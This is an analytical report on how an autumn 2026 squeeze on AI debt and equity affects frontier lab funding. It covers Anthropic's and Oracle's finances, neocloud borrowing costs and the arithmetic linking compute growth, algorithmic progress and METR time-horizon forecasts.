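# Whether a Capital Crunch Would Slow Frontier AI or Shift Its Cost to Governments and Big Tech

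## How frontier AI is paid for and what a capital crunch would cut

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of developing them. The organizations that do this work are called labs. Some, like OpenAI and Anthropic, are separate companies, and others, like Google DeepMind, are part of a larger one. Their biggest expense is compute, the processing capacity they use to train models, run experiments and serve users, and they have relied on outside money to buy enough of it.

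Part of that money became scarce in autumn 2026. New AI debt worldwide fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Michael Parekh's *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (2026). A capital crunch is a period like that, in which investors and lenders supply much less money to AI or charge much more for it. If one lasted, frontier development might halt, slow, or continue with its cost shifted to someone else, most likely a large technology company or a government. Writers disagree about which to expect, partly because they have different kinds of crunch in mind.

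### One dollar, from investor to chip maker

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on the stock market on November 19, 2026, after raising $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026). Investors received shares in the company, with no right to get their money back from it. Anthropic runs its models mostly in other companies' data centers, so a good part of the money goes to cloud providers. These are often hyperscalers, the companies that run data centers on the largest scale, chiefly Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. The providers spend their share on buildings, power equipment and chips from Nvidia or other designers. Four technology giants planned more than $740 billion of capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets like these,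 for 2026.

Some of the money circulates between labs and their suppliers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* gives the example of a plan for Nvidia to invest $100 billion in OpenAI while OpenAI bought more Nvidia chips. Amazon, which rents compute to Anthropic, also put $8.0 billion into Anthropic's convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) between 2023 and 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic also has a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners", according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). If a lab fails, a supplier that has invested in it can lose both a customer and its investment, so it has two reasons to keep the lab alive.

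Lenders finance companies further down the chain. A neocloud is a newer company, such as CoreWeave, that borrows to buy AI chips and rents them out. A special-purpose vehicle is a separate company that exists to own an asset and borrow against it, often keeping the debt off the main user's balance sheet. One such vehicle bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. By Cape Fear Advisors' count, it owes about $35 billion, of which the chip company Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Broadcom's guarantee is a backstop, which is a promise by a company or a government to cover losses, or to buy unsold capacity, if others do not pay. The hyperscalers borrow too. *Concerns grow over AI giants’ hidden debts* (Tom Chivers, 2026) reported that they and the software and cloud company Oracle had built up $1.65 trillion of debt from the data center buildout by July 2026, eight times the figure four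 years earlier.

States pay for AI by buying AI services and investing through sovereign funds (state-owned investment funds). They can also offer their own backstops, though some campaigners, including Matthew Sherer in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, already want politicians to refuse any rescue.

Customers also help pay for frontier AI. Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80% of it from businesses that pay by usage, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Serving customers cost $2.4 billion, while compute and infrastructure for developing future models cost $9.7 billion, about four times as much. A capital crunch would threaten spending on future models long before it threatened spending on serving current customers.

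### The funding identity

Wherever the money comes from, the sums have to balance. For any company in any year:

*spending = operating cash flow + new equity + new debt + state money + cash drawn down*

Operating cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in before capital expenditure. New equity is money from selling shares, and new debt is borrowing minus repayments. State money means government grants and investments, but not subscriptions a government buys, because it buys those as a customer. Cash drawn down is savings the company spends.

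For a hyperscaler, "spending" here is mostly capital expenditure. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure, and when it is negative, the company has to cover the shortfall from other sources. Even very rich companies now do this. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted in June that Google had announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout. For a lab that rents its compute, accountants treat the rent as a running cost and deduct it when calculating operating cash flow. Showing what pays for the lab's research therefore requires adding research costs back to both spending and operating cash flow.

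A hypothetical lab illustrates the three outcomes. It spends 100 a year, including 60 on compute it has contracted to pay for whether or not it uses it. Its lenders then stop lending to it.

| | Before | Slow | Shift | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| New equity | 25 | 25 | 45 | 0 |
| New debt | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State money | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cash drawn down | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
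| Spending | 100 | 80 | 100 | 45 |

If nobody replaces the lenders, spending drops to 80. The lab can still pay the 60 it owes, but the whole cut falls on the other 40, which pays for staff, new experiments and larger training runs. A one-fifth cut in total spending therefore halves the money the lab is free to allocate. If a parent company buys another 20 of shares, spending stays at 100 and the cost shifts to the parent. A government could do the same, and the 20 would then appear one or two rows lower. The halt takes longer. The lenders' exit scares off the shareholders, the savings run out, and the lab has only 45 to pay the 60 it owes. It then fails unless somebody buys it.

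By this arithmetic, losing one source of funding rarely halts a lab by itself. A halt also takes fixed bills and a second source that fails because the first did. Frontier AI as a whole would halt only if every lab stopped, including those inside companies with other profitable businesses.

Anthropic has large cash reserves but also large fixed commitments. It had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still held $131 billion, and it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. (Its first-half loss of about $80 billion came from revaluing notes as its own shares rose, which used no cash.) But it has also promised at least $475 billion in future cloud purchases. It owes much of that however little its customers use, while many of those customers can cut back or leave at short notice, as Kahn points out.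 The $475 billion equals almost fifteen years of revenue at the first half's rate, or about seven at the third quarter's rate of $16.8 billion in three months. Whether the commitment is reckless depends on how fast revenue grows, which nobody knows.

A finished data center should keep running as long as its rent covers power and staff, even if the owner never earns back what it cost to build. That money is a sunk cost, which the owner can't recover whatever it decides next. Investors lost fortunes in Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, yet hardly any of the finished lines went unused, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko explains in Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*. Those railways lasted for generations, though, while AI data centers last perhaps three to five years, according to the same article, so a crunch that outlasted the chips would leave much less usable infrastructure.

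### Cheaper shares, dearer loans, no loans

A fall in share prices makes it more expensive for a company to raise equity, though it doesn't reduce the cash the company already has. A lab that investors value at $100 billion has to sell about 9% of itself to raise $10 billion, while one valued at $50 billion has to sell about 17%. Staff who hold shares feel poorer and may leave. Some reported profits also disappear, because large companies book gains when their stakes in other firms rise in value. Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia recorded $69.2 billion of non-operating gains in the first quarter of 2026, much of it on paper, according to an analysis in DSHR's Blog (2026).

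A capital crunch would affect a hyperscaler mostly through pressure from its shareholders. Liz Hoffman (2026), in *Hyperscalers won't stop spending until shareholders make them*, treats that pressure as the check on spending. It is weaker at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg has formal control and other shareholders can do little to overrule him.

AI share prices can fall a long way without stopping AI development. Benjamin Todd (2024) notes in *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety* that Nvidia's shares lost 60% in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that year. More recently, China's index of AI shares fell 40% while Chinese models gained global market share, according to the economist Dean Baker (2026) in *After the AI Bubble Crashes*. The Chinese case is decent evidence that a crash doesn't halt development immediately, but only weak evidence against a gradual halt,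 because market share measures the use of models that already exist.

A rise in borrowing costs works more gradually, because most existing loans keep their old rates and only new borrowing becomes more expensive. According to Rike and Buchanan's *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (2026), nearly all of CoreWeave's existing debt costs about 7%, but buyers of its ordinary bonds now want 15% to 16%. On $1 billion of debt, a jump from 7% to 15% would add $80 million a year in interest. CoreWeave can pass that on to labs as higher rent or decide not to build. The investor Ruchir Sharma expects the boom to end this way, when bond investors push up long-term rates. Huxiu's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026) ("Who will prick the AI bubble?"), a Chinese version of Sharma's essay in *Foreign Affairs*, predicts a shake-out for most of some 70,000 AI start-ups, while a few survivors carry the technology forward.

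A refusal to lend is worse, because borrowers can't get money at any interest rate. Builders can't finish projects they have started, and borrowers can't refinance loans that fall due. It can also hurt a lab that never borrowed anything, if the lab's supplier relies on loans. Oracle signed a $300 billion contract to provide compute to OpenAI. At the end of its 2026 financial year, it had a negative cash flow of $23.7 billion, nearly $130 billion of debt and $260 billion of lease commitments for AI projects that had yet to begin, according to Fortune (2026). If lenders turned Oracle away, OpenAI could have the money for compute and still not get it. Oracle also depends on OpenAI, and the writer Ed Zitron argues that it can't survive unless OpenAI pays.

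The three troubles tend to occur together. BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) reported that CoreWeave's shares and bonds both fell on October 15, 2026, although its chief executive had pointed to a strong backlog of deals. When a company's bonds fall in price, new borrowing costs it more, because new lenders want the same return that the cheaper old bonds now offer.

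### What people expect a crash to do

Remmelt Ellen, who wants tight restrictions on AI companies, thinks a crash would be the best chance to get them. In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, a forum post written when investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion, Ellen thought the bubble would most likely pop by 2027. The post argues that executives short of money and busy saving their companies would have less energy to fight regulation, journalists would turn on them, and the public would be angry about the waste. Ellen thinks winning restrictions would also take an organized movement of people who rarely work together, such as artists, privacy advocates, environmentalists and some Christians, and that the AI safety community is badly placed to lead one. This view is right only if legislators pass binding limits after a crash that they had refused during the boom, and keep them once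 the money returns.

One commenter on the post doubted that much would change. Failing labs would find buyers who want an AI team (Microsoft might absorb OpenAI), they probably wouldn't all fail at once, and people would keep using AI regardless of the brand. Ellen conceded that a sale or a downsizing was likely, but she expected contagion, because the industry depends on investors believing in future returns and one prominent failure would shake that belief everywhere. The commenter moved slightly, to a 25% chance of a cascading crash. A sale alone would not settle the argument, because the buyer might keep the chatbot but close the research, ending the lab's frontier development while people went on using its AI. A sale would support the commenter's view if the lab's research budget and training runs survived it.

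Another commenter noted that labs can cut training and research at short notice, while data centers need years of steady use to pay for themselves. A slowdown would therefore hurt cloud providers most and leave compute cheap, which might be "a wash" for the labs. Ellen found this alarming because researchers with idle chips and no product deadlines might stumble on more efficient designs. Transformer describes a similar opening for companies rich enough to buy compute at a steep discount, but still expects a crash to delay artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) by scaring off everyone else. The indicators to watch would be chip rental prices and who signs the leases after a fall.

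In October 2026, two journalists at the news site Semafor published opposing views, within two days of each other, on whether a lack of money threatens the AI boom. Liz Hoffman (2026), in *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips*, described growing fear and exasperation among the lenders behind the boom. Reed Albergotti (2026), in *Why the AI bubble fears are overblown*, answered that money will not be what finally derails AI. Both could be right, because money can be the tightest constraint for a year without derailing AI. Finished chips and available power sitting idle for lack of financing would support Hoffman. For Albergotti to be right, labs would have to keep training more capable models even when credit is unavailable for a long time. A string of canceled training runs that labs blamed on funding would be strong evidence against him.

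Anton Leicht, in *Bubble Politics*, gives three reasons to think progress would survive: the leading developers depend less than most on any one version of the future, many of their researchers are there out of conviction, and funding for the next few years of compute is mostly committed. That funding looks less secure now than when Leicht wrote. A commitment to buy compute depends on the buyer's cash and the provider's ability to borrow. Parekh takes the middle position, that everything gets built, "just slower". Delays without cancellations would support this view. Baker expects new data center investment to slow to a trickle, which would show up quickly in hyperscalers' spending plans.

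### Donations and credibility

A crash would also hurt the people who warn about AI. In 2024, Todd, who co-founded the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, pointed out that many donors to AI safety hold wealth that rises and falls with AI shares. Good Ventures, a large philanthropic foundation, appeared to have old investments in Meta, and other donors had stakes in Anthropic. Other assets would probably fall too, so donors' capital might halve. Anthropic was a private company then. It closed its first day of trading worth about $1.76 trillion, so donors' exposure is probably much larger now.

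One commenter urged donors to sell their AI shares, mainly because of the conflict of interest. Todd shared the concern but thought donors would give up an enormous amount by selling. If AI did transform the economy, he argued, someone without AI shares would miss more than 90% of the gains, just when the money would be most useful.

*Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises another possible timing problem: donations matter most if advanced AI goes badly, and AI shares may collapse in that same scenario. However, falling shares usually mean AI has turned out less powerful than people thought, so there is less to fear. Todd allows for some of this and guesses that a 50% fall might delay transformative AI by a couple of years. But the Chinese crash suggests that shares can fall because of weak profits while the technology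 keeps spreading.

Credibility may be the larger loss. Todd expects that people who warned about AI would look like alarmists who fell for another bubble, and that new policy would be harder to pass for some years. Leicht adds that experts on frontier AI earned their standing by correctly predicting that progress would beat expectations, and that a crash would seem to prove them wrong even if the models kept improving. Leicht advises keeping quiet until people are discussing the subject again.

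This seems to contradict Ellen's forecast, but Ellen also expects people who talk about powerful AI after a crash to be ridiculed. All three could be right if the public turned on AI companies over jobs, copyright and electricity bills while losing interest in the risk of catastrophe. Safety groups' income in the year after a fall would test the point about donations. Testing the rest would mean reading the laws that followed to see whether they dealt with the most capable models or only with grievances that were already popular.

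## How much less spending would slow AI progress

Spending takes roughly one and a half to two years to produce a better model, so most of the damage from a crunch that began in autumn 2026 would appear in the models of 2028. The severity would depend mainly on whether researchers can keep finding better algorithms without a fast-growing supply of chips. If they can, a lab whose spending stopped growing would need a little under two years to make the progress it used to make in one, but if they can't, it might need five years.

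### From a loan to a released model

In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American compute. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the chips and money behind AI, traces the financing in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Developers borrowed about $15.2 billion for five data centers before construction began. A special-purpose vehicle leases Google's chips to Anthropic, and its lenders release their money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks of chips arrive. The first racks were in place by August 2026, nine months after the announcement. The lenders should have released about $24 billion of the roughly $35 billion by summer 2027.

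Those chips will probably keep arriving during a crunch, because the lenders have already committed the money. Projects that had not yet borrowed are more at risk. If they needed the same nine months to get their first racks, their chips would have come into use in the second half of 2027.

CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installing delivered chips took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Researchers then run experiments, generate training data and test ideas at small scale before they commit to a design. There are few public figures for this stage, but Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a gap of about three months between a company's research spending and the release of the models it funded.

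The final training run, which produces the released model, can take most of a year. Epoch AI found that training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. They should reach nine months by around 2027, and runs longer than that make little economic sense. Adding up all these steps gives the one and a half to two years, though the figures are rough and projects vary. The delay is also growing. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between starting a project and releasing a product.

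Some cuts would work faster, because a lab short of money could let short-term compute rentals lapse within months. Anthropic's compute bill reached $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and the company blamed a fall in its margins mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute, according to the investment research firm Sacra. Anthropic's longer contracts are harder to drop. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes $417 billion of deals that start in 2026 or 2027 and last one to 20 years, plus $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031.

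### What a lab would cut first

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and only about $500 million of it went to final training runs, according to Denain and Wu. It spent another $1.8 billion on serving users, according to Epoch AI. So roughly 7% of its compute spending went to final runs, 66% to experiments and other research, and 27% to serving users.

Other labs also spend much more on exploring than on final runs. Final runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. All three estimates have wide error bars. The only split available for Anthropic is between research and serving, which took about $4.1 billion and $2.7 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 point to an even larger share for research.

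These figures suggest that the first cuts would be to data centers nobody has started building, which are the easiest to give up. They supply no compute for a year or more, so canceling one saves money now without harming this year's models. Hyperscalers have plenty to cancel, because some of their record spending goes to data center leases and power contracts for future capacity, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Canceling hurts the lab later, when it wants more chips and has nowhere to put them.

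Labs would probably cut free services next. A lab that owes a fixed rent saves little cash by limiting its free users, but it frees up chips for researchers or paying customers. By Forlini's figures, Anthropic earned a little over two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026, so moving chips to paying customers could also ease the cash shortage. The cuts would have a limit, because many future subscribers start as free users.

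A lab short of capital would be more tempted to cut experiments than final training runs. Experiments are the largest part of the compute bill, and customers never see them. A lab that cut them could still release the model it had nearly finished, and the loss would not show until the model after that. Canceling the final training runs at OpenAI in 2024 would have saved only 7% of the compute bill and left the company with no new models to sell.

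For the same reason, a smaller training run is poor evidence of a crunch. GPT-5 used less training compute than the older GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI noted, but companies kept building data centers.

### The arithmetic of a slowdown

Suppose, for illustration, that each year a lab's compute grows 4-fold and its algorithms improve enough to get three times as much from the same chips. The gains multiply, so the lab's effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grows 12-fold. This section counts that growth as one year's progress.

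If compute stops growing, only the 3-fold gain from algorithms is left. After one year the lab is at 3, after two years at 9, and it gets to 12 after about 2.3 years. If compute still doubles every year, effective compute grows 6-fold and the lab needs about 1.4 years. The general formula is:

*years needed = log(old compute growth × algorithmic growth) ÷ log(new compute growth × algorithmic growth)*

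Real rates are close to the illustrative ones. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that compute spending grows 3-fold a year at OpenAI and 4-fold at Anthropic. Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so the two labs should be able to buy about 3.9 and 5.2 times as much compute each year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, which is close to an earlier estimate by other researchers. The table shows how many years each lab would need to make what used to be one year's progress.

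| Compute growth per year after the cut | Illustration (4 × 3) | OpenAI (3.9 × 3.5) | Anthropic (5.2 × 3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 1.3-fold (level spending, better chips) | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 2-fold | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 2.5-fold (recent growth in chip sales) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The first row is harsher than most crunches would be, because compute can grow even when spending doesn't. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025, to the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, which means buyers added about 13 million. If they kept adding 13 million a year, the stock would still grow by two-thirds in the first year and by 40% in the second, ignoring chips that wear out.

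The scenario in the last row might happen without any crunch. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of the world's compute, and Epoch AI expects them to run out of room to do this within a few years. Their growth would then fall toward the industry's, so a crunch in 2029 would slow progress less than the table suggests.

Changes in chip rental prices also make the calculation less certain. Renting a chip for an hour cost about 30% more by May 2026 than at the start of the year, so the labs' budgets have recently bought less computing than assumed in the table. If a crunch pushed rents down, each dollar would buy more.

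The rate of algorithmic progress is the least certain number here. Whitfill and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year. If OpenAI's compute stopped growing, the progress it would otherwise make in one year would take 3 years at the bottom of that range and 1.4 years at the top.

### Whether better algorithms need more chips

The table is also based on the assumption that algorithms would keep improving at the old rate while compute stagnated. That is doubtful, because researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes compute. Whitfill and colleagues take the other extreme in their main model, where algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute and nothing else can make up for a shortage of it.

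They measure capability by time horizon, a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. It measures how hard a task is for people rather than how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a person would.

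The argument then takes three steps. A longer horizon comes from more training compute or from better algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, with ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out. And if training and experimental compute grow in step, the growth rate of the horizon ends up as a fixed multiple of the growth rate of compute:

*horizon growth = a × (1 + b) × compute growth*

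Here growth means the rate of exponential growth, *a* is how strongly the horizon responds to training compute, and *b* is how strongly algorithms respond to experiments. Whitfill and colleagues estimate *a* at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute with the same algorithms gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long.

If compute grows half as fast, the horizon grows half as fast too. If compute grows 2-fold a year instead of 4-fold, it doubles once a year instead of twice, so a year's progress would take 2 years, compared with 1.4 in the table. With level spending, OpenAI would need 5.2 years instead of 1.7. With no compute growth, progress would keep slowing but never quite stop.

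The paper tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms. As the theory predicts, horizon plotted against compute on logarithmic scales was close to a straight line. The evidence is limited, as the paper acknowledges, because it comes from only two families and the line flattens a little at the top. That flattening would worsen the slowdown, because each step up in capability would take more compute than the last. Adding human researchers to the theoretical model barely reduces the slowdown, and halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%.

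AI systems that do research might help more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI doing research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the basis for these conclusions.

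In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argued that a shortage of compute might well not stop AI from speeding up its own development. METR's findings moved him only slightly further toward that view. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he reasons that a doubling of speed rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but that compute could still become the limit a bit later, and that some algorithms may only show up in very large training runs.

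METR observed AI systems doing research while Anthropic's compute spending was growing about 4-fold a year, so the systems had plenty of new chips to use. Nobody has observed them working through a shortage, which is another reason for caution. They also need chips to run on, so a crunch would reduce the number of AI researchers as well as the number of experiments.

Still, the possible gain is large. If AI let OpenAI improve its algorithms 3.5-fold every six months instead of every year, and OpenAI could keep doing so with flat spending, progress that took a year before the crunch would take about 11 months. The crunch would cancel out the speed-up, leaving progress at about its old pace.

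Scarcity might also push researchers to waste less compute. Denain and Wu note that chips sit idle more during experiments than during final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Hardware is also becoming better suited to its work. By Epoch AI's measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so labs could serve the same users with fewer chips and use the rest for research. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, judged in an older report that more efficient hardware and algorithms were unlikely to make up fully for slower growth in compute. That still seems the more likely outcome. Labs already have strong reasons to save compute when they can't get enough of it, so to make up for a crunch they would have to find savings they have so far missed.

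### Forecasts and the measured pace of late 2026

Whitfill and colleagues used their formula to forecast how slower compute growth would affect AI progress. They took OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumed that the slower rate continues after 2030. In this scenario, models would reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033, rather than in 2029 as they would if compute kept growing at its old rate. For tasks of that length at 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

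Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen results is real, even a one-week horizon arrives seven years late, rather than two as in the main forecast. These forecasts do not include a crash, and OpenAI was planning to spend more every year, so a real crunch would start the slow period earlier.

Horizons have grown much faster than in the trend they started from, which had horizons doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow 10-fold a year, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

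Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale, have also been rising faster. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, and Epoch AI wrote in its newsletter that month that this was ahead of the earlier trend of about 14 points a year. Epoch AI had already found an acceleration around 2024, when labs began releasing reasoning models, though that acceleration may be weaker in fields where answers are harder to check than in programming and mathematics.

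This is hard to reconcile with the strict formula, because the rate of horizon growth has nearly doubled while OpenAI's compute has kept growing at roughly 4-fold a year. Something other than compute growth must have sped up. Davidson credits AI's own research work and the gains from reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding successful attempts. The formula could still be right about the direction of the effect, but its dates look much too late.

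If models' time horizon starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach one month (about 167 working hours) around September 2027. If its growth rate halved tomorrow, it would get there in mid-2028, still earlier than the 2029 that Whitfill and colleagues expected with no slowdown. Growth wouldn't halve that soon, because much of the equipment for 2027 already has financing, at least at Anthropic. A crunch would delay later milestones more: the same halving would move the date for tasks that take a person a year (about 2,000 hours) from autumn 2028 to summer 2030.

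Extrapolations like these can go wrong quickly. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after METR had measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, thought the January forecasts were much too conservative. The 12-hour measurement was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, METR reported 27 hours, close to the original forecast, although it had changed the tasks in the meantime.

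The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the estimates of how long people take could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would shift the projected date of a one-month horizon by about four months.

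A larger doubt is whether test tasks resemble real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR says models do worse on messier ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If Naam is right, AI is further from doing a month of real research unaided than the test scores imply, and labs would have less AI labor to fall back on if money for chips ran short.

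## The AI credit squeeze of autumn 2026

Money for chips ran short in autumn 2026, but only for some borrowers. Lenders backed away from neoclouds and half-built data centers, while the richest technology companies kept raising enormous sums. Despite the squeeze, by November companies had sold about three times as much AI debt in 2026 as in all of 2025.

### Rising interest rates

The squeeze started outside AI. The Iran war and high oil prices pushed bond yields to their highest level in more than 20 years, and the Federal Reserve resumed raising interest rates to fight inflation, according to Ma (2026) in *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?* A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets at today's price, so it rises when the price falls. When government bonds pay more, other borrowers usually have to pay more too.

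Data center owners are especially exposed to rising borrowing costs because long leases often fix the rent they charge, which keeps them from passing the increase on to tenants. The best-rated data center bonds yielded less than 5% at the start of 2026 and nearly 7% by October, according to a Morgan Stanley strategist quoted in 金融界's *AI债务融资激增* (2026) ("AI debt financing surges"). Two extra percentage points on $5 billion of debt cost an owner $100 million a year.

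AI borrowing probably pushed interest rates up as well. Rich Privorotsky of Goldman Sachs makes this argument in Dong's *SpaceX、博通、甲骨文密集天量发债！* ("SpaceX, Broadcom and Oracle rush to sell huge debts"). Anyone who expects scarce compute to return 20% to 30% a year will happily borrow at 8% or 9%. Households, small firms and governments then have to compete for the same savings, which raises rates for everyone, including AI borrowers.

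### What the fall from $113 billion to $23 billion counts

The best-known figure from the squeeze is the drop in new AI debt that Parekh reported, from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. Mills (2026), in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects*, credits it to the *Financial Times*, but the original source appears to be a Morgan Stanley report from early October, which Gao summarizes in *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”* ("AI bond issuance suddenly hits the brakes in September").

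Morgan Stanley counts new AI-related debt that companies sell worldwide, in any currency. The count includes bonds from highly rated companies as well as junk bonds and leveraged loans, which are debts of companies with low credit ratings. It excludes share sales and doesn't measure how much companies spend on construction that month.

In September, no company sold an investment-grade (highly rated) AI bond in the United States. Amazon sold £4.25 billion of sterling bonds, and the Japanese investment group SoftBank sold about $10 billion of junk bonds, which made up over 40% of the month's total.

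June was also an unusual baseline. Morgan Stanley had counted nearly $236 billion of AI debt issuance by the end of May, according to Reuters' *Global AI debt issuance to top $500 billion in 2026* (2026), and $466 billion by the end of September. 金融界's *10月仅50亿美元！AI杠杆融资突然遇冷* (2026) ("Only $5 billion in October") puts the total at $646 billion by November 11. Subtracting each total from the next gives a rough history of the year.

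| Period in 2026 | New AI debt | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| January to May | $236 billion | $47 billion |
| June | $113 billion | $113 billion |
| July and August | $94 billion | $47 billion |
| September | $23 billion | $23 billion |
| October to about November 10 | $180 billion | about $130 billion |

Compared with a normal month, borrowing in September was down by about half rather than 80%, and it then rose above its June pace. This assumes that Morgan Stanley kept the same definition throughout, which seems likely because it compared both later totals with the same $216 billion for 2025. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports two different counts, a market estimate of $599 billion for 2026 and a Federal Reserve measure that had passed $680 billion by October.

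Morgan Stanley described the September slowdown as a pause. It cited heavy borrowing by companies earlier in the year, delays to new sites over permits, power and politics, and higher interest rates that forced project developers to renegotiate. The bank earns fees from selling bonds, so it has an incentive to be optimistic, but the rebound proved it right about large companies.

It was much less accurate about weaker borrowers. New junk bonds and leveraged loans for AI came to about $14 billion in September and only $5 billion in October. The whole $5 billion was a single loan to Volta, a neocloud, and JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs had to offer lenders a yield above 11% to sell it. Morgan Stanley expected this part of the market to stay quiet until the end of the year.

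### Oracle's delayed campus

Oracle was the first large company to get into trouble. In July, the agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB-, one step above junk. In September, Oracle sent a force majeure notice (a claim that events beyond its control prevent it from meeting a contract) over Project Jupiter, a huge data center campus in New Mexico. It wanted to postpone payments because the project was late.

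Banks including Santander and Jefferies were then trying to sell about $18 billion of loans for the campus to other investors. Buyers worried about construction delays, Oracle's growing debts and whether the site would get power, according to 商傳媒's *AI債務市場急凍* (2026) ("AI debt market freezes"). In September, dealers quoted the loans at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. Selling them all at 90 cents would have cost the banks $1.8 billion.

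A bank that can't sell its old loans has less room for new ones, so one project whose debt won't sell can hold up financing for sound projects. The head of technology lending at a large European bank, quoted anonymously in *AI债务融资激增*, said that the bank was close to its limit and that selling debt or passing on the risk could take five months. Some of the insurers that normally take on part of the risk had also reached or were near their limits on data centers.

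By October 8, insuring Oracle's debt against default for five years cost a record 2.61% of the debt per year. Dealers turn this price into a chance of default with a simple rule:

*yearly chance of default ≈ yearly insurance cost ÷ share of the debt lost in a default*

They usually assume that lenders would lose 60% in a default, which puts the chance of default at 2.61 ÷ 0.6, or about 4.4% a year and roughly 20% over five years. That is probably too high as a forecast, because sellers of insurance also charge for taking the risk. Still, Oracle's bonds due in 2056 yielded more than 8%, above the average for bonds rated several steps into junk.

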